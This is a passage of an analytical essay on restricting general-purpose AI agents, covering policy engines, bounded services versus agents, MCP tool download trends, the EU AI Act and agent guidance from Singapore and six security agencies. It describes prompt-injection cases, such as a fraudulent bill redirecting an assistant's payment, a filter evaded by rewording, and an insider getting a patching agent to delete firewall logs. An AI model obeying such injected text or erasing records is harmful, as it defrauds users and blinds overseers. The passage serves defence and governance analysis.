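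Tiffany and colleagues chose a model to write the policy, and they have a reasonable answer to the objection that one fallible model is now limiting another. The policy-writing model deserves more trust than the agent because it never reads untrusted text, except where the user has delegated part of the task to a document. Its job is also much easier, since it only has to translate one request, while the agent has to complete dozens of steps.

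But the engine only guarantees that the agent follows the policy. It still depends on the model to write a policy that matches the request, and the model wrote some that were too strict, like the one for the London hotel, and others that were too loose. On Toolathlon, 16% of the successful attacks got through because the model wrote a looser policy than it could have, often by naming a folder when it should have named a file. In one AgentDojo case, the model misspelled an argument's name, so the check never applied to the real argument. Comparing the policy with the tool's description would have caught that mistake.

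Better models will probably make fewer such errors, but they can't supply details the user left out. If the user writes "reply to Bob" and two people called Bob have written, Sapien permits a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that the system could detect ambiguous requests and ask the user what they mean before it writes the policy.

The user could write the policy instead, but Sapien's policies are patterns of tool calls with conditions in Python, and few people could write them. Letting users write policies in plain language would remove that obstacle, but in Yan's experiment, the people who set their own rules did worse than those who approved each action.

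As a compromise, the model could draft the policy and the user could read a short version of it. For the refund, the short version could be one sentence allowing a single payment to someone who paid the user last week, for the same amount. Most people could check that in a few seconds. None of these studies tried this, and a policy for a task with forty steps would be much longer, so users might well approve it without reading it.

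An organisation that knows its procedures is better placed to limit a general agent. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM in which the operator writes policies for a general agent called CUGA. The policies can block a request before the agent sees it, add step-by-step guidance to the prompt, add warnings to the descriptions of tools, require a person's approval for a risky call, and fix the format of the answer. On two sets of office tasks, one in health insurance and one in back-office work, the share of completed tasks rose by 15 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model and the test.

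This is the opposite of the losses in the other tests because many of these policies are instructions rather than limits. One was a warning about functions that often fail, and another specified which functions to combine for a certain kind of question. Shlomov and colleagues measured completed tasks, not harmful actions prevented, and used only 53 tasks, all with established procedures. The policies also add text to the prompt, which makes each task more expensive. Still, the results show that an operator who knows the work can restrict a general agent without making it less useful, though this takes much of the effort needed to define a bounded agent.

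The policies also differ in how easily they can be bypassed. CUGA recognises a forbidden request by its keywords or its similarity to an example. In the team's demonstration, this check blocks a request to delete every contact in a customer database but misses a reworded destructive request. The approval rule catches the reworded request because that rule checks the function the agent is about to call, not the request's wording.

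Another advantage of rules about actions is that some don't depend on the task. The company can write the customer-file rule once, review it, and apply it to every request the agent receives. Kaptein and colleagues propose templates for such rules, so that a compliance officer only has to choose the data, actions and approvals that a rule covers. A few standing rules stop fewer attacks than a good task-specific policy would, but they still apply when the model misreads the request.

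An operator can combine a standing rule with narrower limits that a model writes for each request. The photographer's rule could be that no money goes to a bank account she hasn't confirmed. If the model wrongly concludes that keeping her inbox under control includes paying the printer, the rule still blocks payment to the new account until she confirms it. The rule would also delay payment if the printer really had changed accounts, and she might pay that bill late.

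## The case for many narrow services and the pull toward general tools

A policy engine makes a general-purpose agent behave like a bounded one for the length of a request. An older idea is to meet most needs with bounded systems instead, so that people can write most of the rules once. Much of this thinking predates today's agents and came from people worried about AI far more capable than humans. Critics replied that users would choose broader agents anyway, and there is now some data to test that prediction.

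### What each proposal would restrict

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI" in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI. By "tool AI" he meant a whole AI system that only gives advice. *Tools versus agents*, a forum post about the critique, quotes his definitions. Tool AIs and agents both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. A tool AI then shows the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. If someone asked how to prevent human suffering and the system found two plans, one to cure all diseases and one to kill everyone, a tool AI would display both, and a person could reject the second.

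Karnofsky's main example, which Branwen (2016) quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thought a very general AI could work the same way, since nearly all software calculates and executes in separate steps, and the developer can leave out the execution. His proposal restricts action but lets the system advise on anything. The literature assistant that can only search and answer fits his description.

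Someone still has to judge whether the advice is good. Branwen points out that a summary may leave out a plan's main drawback, and that people check less as they come to trust the system. His worry seems justified, given the Claude Code users who approved more than 90% of its requests.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, would let AI systems act but give each one a limited task. He calls the result *comprehensive AI services*. One service might translate text, another might design machine parts, and others would develop new services. The limit applies to what a system does, and its knowledge can be as broad as the task requires. A translation system may need extensive knowledge of history and chemistry to translate well, but it only turns one text into another. The airline's booking agent already works like this, since the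 model behind it has knowledge of far more than flights. In slides from the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler calls his account "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He expects AI to develop roughly this way and also thinks it should, so his account is more a forecast than a proposal for a ban.

In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay revised in March 2025, Future of Life Institute co-founder Anthony Aguirre (2023) argues for closing the "gates" to AI that is autonomous, general-purpose and smarter than people. *Keep the Future Human* proposes that governments set hard global limits to hold AI's general capability at about the human level, with the option of going further later, given strong safety guarantees and after a global dialogue. Its chapter *Engineering the future* favours building many other forms of AI in the meantime. Because the limit applies to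 the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, it seems to leave room for a system that outperforms people at one task.

The proposals would have quite different effects on the photographer whose assistant finds a $480 bill from her printer at two in the morning:

| Proposal | What it restricts | What could happen to the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Action | The system recommends paying the bill or checking it, and she does the rest |
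| Bounded services | The task of each system | A payment service pays the bill if it matches an order and an approved account |
| No AI that is autonomous, general-purpose and smarter than people | The combination | A general-purpose assistant could still pay the bill, provided its general capability stayed near the human level |

Aguirre's limit would do little for her, because her risk comes from what the assistant can access, not from superhuman ability. He accepts that AI below the limit would still pose many risks and need good design and management. His proposal addresses a different danger, the loss of human control to systems that people can't match, and would have to work alongside ordinary limits on access.

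### How narrow services could add up to general capability

Drexler argues that bounded AI services could substitute for a general-purpose agent by dividing work among themselves, as people in organisations do to achieve things no individual can. A chemical company needs people who understand organic chemistry, finance and mechanical engineering, but it doesn't need one person who understands all three. It also needs managers, whose knowledge overlaps only a little with that of the specialists. Drexler expects some AI services to coordinate the others in a similar way.

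Software would then have to find the right service for each task. Drexler suggests representing every task and every service as a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that similar tasks get similar vectors. A common measure of similarity between a task `t` and a service `s` is the cosine of the angle between them:

`similarity(t, s) = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)`

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. With hundreds or thousands of dimensions, two vectors chosen at random will almost always score close to 0, so a clearly higher score is evidence of a match. A request to move Thursday's photo shoot would score high against a calendar service and low against a translation service. If no service scores high, a service that develops other services could try to fill the gap. Drexler compares the services to tiles covering a floor, where a versatile service is a large tile. He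 proposed this as a way to think about the problem and a possible technique, and didn't build the system.

Drexler also shows how a very broad goal might be divided. Researchers had worried that a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that cancer research consists of many jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals and treating patients. Separate systems could do these jobs, and people would keep control of investment, experiments on living subjects and clinical care, where law and ethics already require it. No single system would have the goal of curing cancer, so none would have a reason to kidnap anyone.

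Part of Drexler's technical case has held up poorly. In 2019 he thought it would be surprising if one type of network were best for playing Go, recognising faces and translating French, and he expected diminishing returns from making a single system more general. Developers have since built single models that can write code, search the literature and sort a mailbox. He also cites a translation network that learned to send sentence fragments to a few specialists among thousands of small internal networks. This is evidence that specialisation is efficient, but the specialists are parts of one model, and an operator can't give each its own permissions.

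General models don't rule out bounded services, though, because a developer can build ten services on the same model and give each its own list of tools. The better argument for separate services is that they are easier to oversee, even if a single model could do all the work. A company can test a product with one purpose thoroughly before releasing it. It can also have one service propose a plan and an independent one criticise it, and it can replace either service without changing the rest.

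### When linked services act as one agent

Suppose the photographer replaces her assistant with four services, which sort mail, manage her calendar, send messages and pay bills. Each has a short list of tools and rules that can be checked. To avoid passing information between them herself, she adds a coordinator and tells it to keep her inbox under control. The mail service labels the printer's message as a bill, and the coordinator passes the amount and the new account number to the payment service. The payment service confirms that $480 is under its limit and pays, then the message service tells the printer that the money is on its way.

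Each service has followed its own rules, but together they have done what OpenClaw would have done, and if the bill was fraudulent, she has lost the money in the same way. The objection to Drexler's proposal is that enough linked services may amount to a general-purpose agent, with the added problem that nobody wrote rules for the combined system.

Drexler concedes that combinations of services could reproduce any behaviour of a general agent, and that coupled services might develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he calls for more study of the conditions that would keep services safe. He also expects that someone will build a fully general agent unless others actively prevent it.

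He still thinks a set of services differs from a single agent, since an outsider can query each service separately or get a second opinion from a competing one. Services that are fixed functions also can't negotiate with one another or adapt to another system's aims. That holds for a payment service made of ordinary code, but it is less reassuring when each service is a language model that reads what the others send. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that an attacker's text can become an instruction as it passes between such services.

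Dividing the work into services therefore helps most when each service checks important facts itself. If the payment service looks up the order and pays only accounts the photographer has confirmed, a fooled coordinator can't redirect the money. If it accepts whatever account number the coordinator supplies, the four narrow services protect her little more than one broad assistant did.

### Why agents may win anyway

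Branwen thinks users will abandon advice-only systems for agents, no matter how much safer the advice-only systems might be. His economic argument is that keeping a person involved limits how fast a task can be done. If the person accounts for a fraction `h` of the time a task takes, then by Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up the machine's part can make the whole task at most `1/h` times as fast. In Branwen's example, a person causes half the delay in a trading program's decisions, so the program can become at most twice as fast while that person stays involved.

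Human review also takes up a larger share of the total time as agents get faster. Suppose an agent takes 50 minutes to write a piece of software and a person takes ten to review it. Skipping the review would save a sixth of the total time. If a better agent needs only five minutes, skipping the same review would save two thirds, so the temptation to skip it is much greater.

People who work with a program may also stop adding anything to its results. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Branwen, by about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, and the human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing opening moves. He adds that users mostly want results. Drivers, for example, want to get to their destination,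 and directions are only a substitute for being taken there.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as more convenient. An agent can choose to only give advice, so it should perform at least as well as an advice-only system, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help. It can also learn faster by choosing what to look at next. For example, researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. Branwen finds the same benefit throughout AI research, in systems that choose which part of an input to focus on, which examples to train on or how long to compute.

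This is a good argument against a system that passively answers from whatever it receives. But most of the choices on Branwen's list happen inside the computation or only involve gathering information. A literature assistant that chooses its own searches gets much of the benefit without needing permission to send an email. The argument also doesn't show that a general-purpose agent will beat a bounded one, since Drexler's services can act too. In the medical tests by Hong and colleagues, an agent with eight narrow tools and checks completed about as many tasks as one with two general tools.

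The economic argument is harder to answer. Drexler accepts it for missile defence and financial trading, where deciding slowly means losing. For larger decisions, he thinks people have time to stay in charge, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can quickly pick one. That seems right for a company choosing a strategy once a year. Drexler pays less attention to decisions that each allow enough time but are very numerous. At the software company that He et al. studied, nobody needed to merge code within seconds, yet human review declined because there were so many changes.

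Branwen allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. There is evidence of such caution in a survey cited by Stein, where 68% of organisations that deploy agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

### What developers download

If Branwen is right, tools that act should be gaining on tools that only read or analyse. If there is also a pull towards general tools, browsers and shells should be gaining on tools for a single service. Stein's study can test both predictions, at least for publicly available agent tools.

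Stein looked at MCP servers, small programs that package one or more tools for an agent to use. He searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of such servers, and found 73,338 candidates. He removed duplicates, servers that no user had starred, and pages that weren't working servers, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A Claude model then labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action, and each server as narrow-purpose or general-purpose. The server labels assume that all of a server's tools work in the same environment. To estimate which tools people use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download counts from November 2024 to February 2026.

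| Measure | Start of the period | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads among tools from registered companies | 21% | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% | 50% |
| Public tools available | 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 |

Branwen predicted the rise in action tools, which has been large. Much of it comes from tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Servers that could act made up 94% of general-purpose server downloads, while 95% of downloaded perception tools were narrow. Stein concludes that the most consequential actions may be happening in the least controlled environments.

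The move towards general-purpose tools is much smaller, and the data can't show where it will end. The curve Stein fitted has their share of downloads levelling off at 55%, but the range of uncertainty runs from 50% to 100%. Narrow tools still made up about 86% of all those published, and they received about 55% of downloads over the period. Developers are building many of the narrow services Drexler had in mind, but users also download a small number of general tools very often.

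Even narrow tools may be used by agents that aren't bounded. The study counts tools, not agents, so a mail tool, a calendar tool and a payment tool added to one assistant count as three narrow downloads. The figures also don't show whether a person approves each action, because that depends on how the user has set up the agent.

### How far the figures can be trusted

Downloads count installations, and an installed tool may never run. A coding agent may reinstall the same server each time it starts on a fresh virtual machine, so one busy team can add many downloads, while a company that keeps its own copy adds none. Stein also has to assume that each installation uses every tool on the server once. He therefore treats the numbers as a guide to relative trends and warns that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

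Including the tools missing from the data could shift the balance toward either narrow or general tools. The data exclude ready-made connectors in products such as Claude.ai and the private tools that companies build for themselves. Many of these are probably narrow, such as an airline's cancellation function, which the airline has no reason to publish. But Codex comes with a shell and web search, general-purpose tools that nobody has to download separately. Stein found that servers mainly for software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of downloads, so the trends describe programmers much better than office workers or hospitals. A programmer's general-purpose tool may also run inside a closed workspace that effectively limits what it can do.

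The label that separates narrow from general-purpose tools is the least reliable part of the study. Six people with graduate training in machine learning each labelled 100 servers, and they agreed with the model 72% of the time. *Kappa*, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.3 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Stein describes this as only fair. Since about 79% of the servers carried the narrow label, a person who called every server narrow would probably have agreed with the model more often than these six did. The labels for perception, reasoning and action tools were much more reliable, with 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.7.

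Random labeling errors would tend to hide a trend rather than create one. But downloads are concentrated on popular servers, so mislabeling a few of them could move the result by several points. Playwright, a browser tool that contributed to the rise, is at least easy to label. The growth of action tools seems well established for programmers, while the nine-point rise in general-purpose tools seems likely but uncertain.

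### Why a payment tool is easier to monitor than a browser

A narrow tool tells a regulator what it is for. Stein tested this in a trial with the UK's financial authorities, which wanted early signs that agents were starting to move money. A payment tool's description and the inputs it requires, such as an amount and a recipient, show what it can do. The model used them to place each server on a scale:

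- No payment functions.
- Information only, such as past invoices.
- Creating a payment request or link.
- Paying through another company, such as Stripe or PayPal.
- Paying directly, for example by sending cryptocurrency.

Stein reports that the number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The count may be somewhat high, since the underlying chart covers servers with any payment tools, which could include some that only display invoices. Payment servers increased about 34-fold, but the total number of public tools increased about 36-fold over the same months, so payments seem to have grown only about as fast as the market.

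Within payments, Stein found a trend towards tools that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrency, where there is less regulation and less chance of reversing a mistake. Regulators can see such tools early. A server for a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official one followed in April. Interviews and surveys would show more precisely who uses a tool and why, but they take months or years to detect a new tool.

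None of this works for a browser, because its clicking function has the same description whether the agent is reading a bank's opening hours or transferring money. A thousand more downloads of a browser tool could mean a thousand more agents making payments, or none. Blocking the tool would stop every harmless use, whereas a regulator worried about cryptocurrency could ask about one wallet tool without affecting anything else. Stein acknowledges that if general-purpose tools keep gaining share, counting tools will reveal less about what agents do in any one industry.

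He suggests watching *skills* instead, which are published instructions for doing a particular job with an agent's general tools. A skill for filing tax returns reveals more about its purpose than the browser it relies on. But a user can give the same instructions in an ordinary request, which nobody publishes. Agents may also start writing their own tools as they work, and Stein says his method would then stop being useful. Writing tools appears to have become easy, since the share of new servers with traces of help from an AI coding agent rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

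Companies that provide models could report how people use their agents, though this depends on access to private data and may miss the most sensitive uses. A regulator could also look at the action itself. A bank sees a transfer's amount and recipient whichever tool the agent used, but it may not know that an agent made the transfer if the agent used the customer's login. Stein mentions proposals to give agents their own identifiers, which would help with this. He also suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate large transfers and legal registrations. This rule would apply equally to agents with a payment tool and agents with a browser.

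## Laws and official guidance written around purpose

A rule about large transfers applies to an action, while the European Union's AI Act mostly regulates a system according to the use it is sold for. Two sets of official guidance from 2026, one from Singapore and one from six cybersecurity agencies, focus on what an agent can access and do. The same agent can look dangerous when judged by its intended use and harmless when judged by its access and abilities, or the reverse. A law based on purpose is especially hard to apply to a general-purpose agent, because the agent's use depends on what someone asks it to do.

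### How the AI Act sorts systems

The Act has no special rules for agents, but its definition of an AI system fits them well enough. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, describes an AI system as machine-based and "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy".

The Act bans a few uses and applies its strictest requirements to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because it is meant for a field listed in the Act's Annex III. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists employment, education, migration, biometrics and access to essential services among these fields. itcko's guide for IT teams, *EU AI Omnibus*, specifically names recruitment.

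For the Annex III fields, classification depends more on the system's *intended purpose* than on what the software could do. The Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The definition refers to the information the provider supplies (artificialintelligenceact.eu), so a regulator can start from documents before anyone runs the system. For example, the same model can sort holiday photographs or job applications, but only the second use is in Annex III.

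According to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, the concept of intended purpose comes from product safety law and fits poorly with systems such as ChatGPT that have no specific purpose. The EU AI Act partly addresses this problem with separate rules for general-purpose models. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #7* (2024) distinguishes a general-purpose *model*, which "displays significant generality", from a *system* built on it. An agent is a system in this sense because it combines a model with tools and permissions.

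Different companies may provide the model and the system, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that duties may apply at both levels. The model provider's duties don't depend on what a customer later does with the model. According to the European Commission, if a model presents systemic risks, meaning risks that could significantly affect the whole EU market, its provider must also evaluate it, report incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

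### An agent sold to screen job applications

Suppose a software company sells an agent, built on another firm's model, that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The company states on its sales page that the agent is for recruitment. That intended purpose makes the agent high-risk.

The seller is the *provider*. The definition, which Germany's Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, covers anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it "under its own name or trademark". The employer that uses the agent is the *deployer*. Both have duties, but the provider must document how the system works and put it through a conformity assessment, which establishes whether it meets the Act's requirements. The provider of a bounded agent is well placed to do this because it knows the agent will rank applicants and can test the rankings on sample applications before selling it.

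An employer that builds its own screening agent on a bought model is both provider and deployer, so these duties still apply. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text of the rules on shared responsibility, sets out how someone other than the original provider can become the provider. A reseller that puts its own name on the screening agent becomes its provider, though a contract may divide the duties differently. An employer also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the agent and the agent remains high-risk.

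Article 25 also requires the seller to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model, tools or other components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the seller needs to comply. Suppliers that publish free, open-source tools are exempt, but those that publish general-purpose models are not, even if the models are free and open-source. An agent assembled largely from public MCP servers could therefore contain many parts whose developers don't have to help the seller comply.

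### A general assistant asked to do the same job

Suppose instead that the employer has no screening software. Its staff use a general assistant that the developer sells for office work and that has access to company mail and files. A manager asks it to read 80 applications, rank them and draft rejections for the bottom 60. The applicants are in about the same position as before, but the Act is much harder to apply.

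The analysis starts with what the developer said about the assistant. If the developer recommended it for recruitment in sales material, recruitment is probably part of the intended purpose, and the developer is already the provider of a high-risk system. If the material covers only letters, spreadsheets and meetings, the assistant probably wasn't high-risk when the employer bought it.

In that case, Article 25's rule on a change of purpose may apply. A deployer becomes the provider if it modifies the intended purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", in a way that makes it high-risk. The original developer then stops being the provider of that specific system. An office that has never written software would then have to demonstrate that a product it rents complies with the Act.

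The developer would normally have to help. The text as amended in July 2026 mentions technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But the developer does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and most developers would have an obvious reason to include it. The employer could then have a provider's duties without the documents needed to carry them out. This is somewhat fair if the employer ignored a clear warning, but the manager who made the request may never have seen the terms.

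It also isn't clear that the manager's request modifies the intended purpose. On a narrow reading, the purpose is whatever the developer's documents specify, and a request outside them is misuse rather than modification. Nobody would then be the provider of a high-risk system, even though an AI system had ranked 80 applicants. On a broad reading, using the assistant for hiring is enough, and one employee could make the company a provider without anyone else noticing. A standing instruction to rank every new application looks much more like a modification than a single request does, but Article 25 doesn't specify when use becomes modification.

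| | Agent sold for screening | General assistant asked to screen |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Recruitment, as the seller states | Office work, unless the developer also promotes it for recruitment |
| Provider of the high-risk system | The seller | The employer, if it has modified the purpose |
| Who must help the provider | Suppliers of the model, tools and components, apart from free open-source tools | The developer, unless it has ruled out high-risk use |
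| Main uncertainty | Whether later changes are substantial | Whether a request modifies the purpose |

CEE Legal Matters raises the same difficulty, asking who should be responsible for due diligence when someone uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk application. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that repurposing can move a system into a higher risk tier, and that operators must anticipate when a change will trigger new duties. A company planning a new product can do that, but it is much harder when any of a company's 500 employees can give a general-purpose assistant a new use by typing a sentence.

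### When the duties begin

None of the high-risk duties apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas, the duties for systems in the Annex III fields now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Omnibus also clarified which systems get a grace period, so some may have longer to comply.

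Both employers in the example therefore have more than a year before these duties could affect them, though other laws, such as those against discrimination in hiring, already apply. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. For now, the Act regulates the model behind the manager's assistant more closely than the use of that assistant to choose employees.

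### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's government launched a framework specifically for agents in January 2026. The current version, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), dates from May and takes account of comments from more than 60 companies. Purpose is one of many factors in the framework, and it matters because an error in a financial transaction does more harm than an error in a meeting summary. An organisation should also consider whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, whether its actions are reversible, and how freely it chooses its own steps.

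The framework then recommends giving each agent only the tools and data its task requires. A coding assistant with up-to-date software documentation, for example, may not need to search the whole web. Where a standard procedure exists, the agent should follow it instead of planning every step itself. It should do risky work, such as running code, in an isolated environment, and the organisation should be able to take a faulty agent offline. Like Kaptein and colleagues, IMDA prefers access controls to instructions in the prompt.

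One of its case studies shows how much risk can vary within a single purpose. Dayos, a business software company, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Before deploying it, Dayos scored each type of request by how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and live software releases. A law that classified this agent only by its purpose would treat a password reset and a security change alike.

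Another case study comes from X0PA, whose agents work in recruitment. Recruiters and hiring managers decide who is shortlisted and who is finally selected. They see a matching score and the reasons for each ranking, and can overrule it. X0PA trains them to look out for applicants with unusual careers, whom the agents may misjudge. This design is sensible, but the case study doesn't report how often recruiters disagree with the agents, and a recruiter who always accepts the agents' top five leaves the decision to them. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, since a very low rate or a very short time may indicate that they have stopped checking.

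IMDA recommends that each agent have its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and that the organisation keep a central list of its agents. Records should show whether an agent acted on its own or on someone's behalf. An agent acting for a user should never have more authority than that user. These measures would help when a personal assistant uses its owner's credentials, which makes its messages look like the owner's. IMDA concedes that current identity systems do not work well when one agent acts for several people with different permissions, or creates other agents to do part of its work.

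Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance with the framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

### The joint guidance on careful adoption

In May, six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published stricter guidance. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends never giving an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the hiring agents in the example, because job applications contain a lot of personal information. It also rules out any assistant that can read a whole mailbox.

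| | Singapore's framework | Joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The minimum the task needs, enforced by access controls | An approved list of tools and versions, with regular checks |
| Access | The minimum data, with risky work in isolation | Never broad or unrestricted, with credentials that expire after the job |
| Autonomy | Set procedures where possible, and human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Low-risk tasks first, more independence in stages, and human approval for high-impact actions |
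| Identity | A unique identity for each agent, tied to someone accountable | A unique cryptographic identity, with no access for any agent missing from a trusted registry |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Recommendations |

The two documents share most of their methods but differ on how much access is acceptable. Singapore's framework includes a case study of Stability Solutions, whose 26 internal agents work around the clock with access to as much company information as possible. The company gives its one public-facing agent a separate, selected set of data, and employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent sees them. IMDA presents this arrangement as an example of matching controls to exposure. The six agencies would presumably object to the internal agents, because an attacker who got control of one could reach almost all of the company's information.

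One of the agencies' own hypothetical scenarios shows why a declared purpose is not enough to limit an agent. An organisation sets up an agent to install security patches and lets it write to most of the file system so that it can do the job. A malicious insider with no special IT privileges asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs" at the same time. The agent does both, deleting records that might have exposed an attack. It is another confused deputy, because its purpose is narrow and known to everyone but its permissions allow much more.

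The agencies also say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action. For access control, they refer to Zero Trust Architecture, a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that describes an approach in which a system checks each request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. The document wasn't written for agents, and the agencies describe the standards for securing agents as immature.

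### Official advice on OpenClaw

Singapore has also applied its framework to OpenClaw, an assistant of the broadest kind. In May 2026 IMDA published advice on it, drawing on the experience of two government agencies and of companies including Grab and Microsoft. IMDA warns that OpenClaw launched with limited security controls and is hard to deploy safely.

Organisations should avoid using it as supplied in mission-critical environments, including systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. They should also keep it off primary work or personal devices that hold sensitive data. They should use several agents with narrow, clearly defined rules instead of one "all-powerful" agent. The photographer's assistant, which can read clients' mail and pay suppliers, goes against most of this advice.

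IMDA's advice is for organisations rather than individuals, and it is not a ban. Splitting the work among several agents helps only if each agent checks what the others send it. The case study is still useful because it assesses the assistant by its access and settings, which doesn't require knowing what anyone will ask it to do.

### Where purpose is a good test and where it isn't

Purpose-based rules work well for a bounded agent whose seller declares one use. The seller can test for that use, the buyer knows what the seller has tested, and a regulator can compare the product with its documents. Purpose-based rules also cover dangers that a list of permissions would not reveal. An agent that can only read job applications and rank them could unfairly deny thousands of people an interview if its rankings are biased. A security engineer might reasonably call the same agent low-risk because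 it cannot delete files or send money, much like the CV scorer that the National Cyber Security Centre used as an example of limited damage.

The reverse can happen with a general-purpose agent. While the photographer's assistant pays a printing bill, it probably isn't high-risk under the Act, because paying suppliers isn't among the fields listed above. The assistant has access to a shell, her mailbox and her money, but the Act's categories depend little on such access. If she asked it to choose between applicants for a job at her studio, its legal position might change within seconds, even though its permissions stayed the same. No developer can test an assistant in advance for every use its customers will think of.

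Defenders of the Act can reply that a law could place some duties on deployers or model providers, or attach them to particular actions, rather than placing every duty on the company that first sold the system.

Duties on deployers make sense because the employer is often the only party that can find out what its staff use the assistant for. Article 25 already shifts duties toward deployers. But the employer is also the party least able to examine the model, and the developer can decline to help by ruling out high-risk uses in advance. A prudent employer would therefore try to stop its general assistant from becoming a hiring system. It could adopt a staff policy against using the assistant for hiring, but a busy manager may forget it. Permissions that stop the assistant from opening job applications would keep it within its declared purpose more dependably, though a manager could still paste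 applications into the chat.

Duties on models apply however the model is used, which is their main advantage for general-purpose agents. They suit dangers that are present wherever the model is used, such as skill at breaking into computers. But a model company can't assess how much damage an agent could do if someone else will assemble it later. According to Meta, the flaw behind the Instagram thefts was in separate code, so an evaluation of the model alone would also have missed it.

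Rules about actions apply to an agent almost regardless of its purpose. A rule that a person must approve every payment above a certain amount covers both a payroll system and an assistant tidying an inbox. IMDA's framework recommends human approval for permanent deletions, outgoing communications and payments. In one of its case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company, describes a payroll agent that works within limits of this kind. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential stating which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the largest total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks each action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent sees reference numbers in place of salaries and bank details, so it can't leak them.

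An authority could require similar limits for any agent that moves money, and a bank could enforce some of them without knowing which software made the request. Such a rule would still work as tool counts become less informative, because it applies to the payment rather than the tool. It would need thresholds that avoid approval fatigue, though.

Rules about actions don't cover hiring well. A rule could require the manager to approve the 60 rejection emails before the assistant sends them. But the manager might only ask for a ranking, read it in the chat and telephone the top five applicants. The assistant would not have sent, changed or spent anything, so there would be no action to block. A duty based on purpose could still apply, provided the employer found out about the request and recognised it as recruitment.
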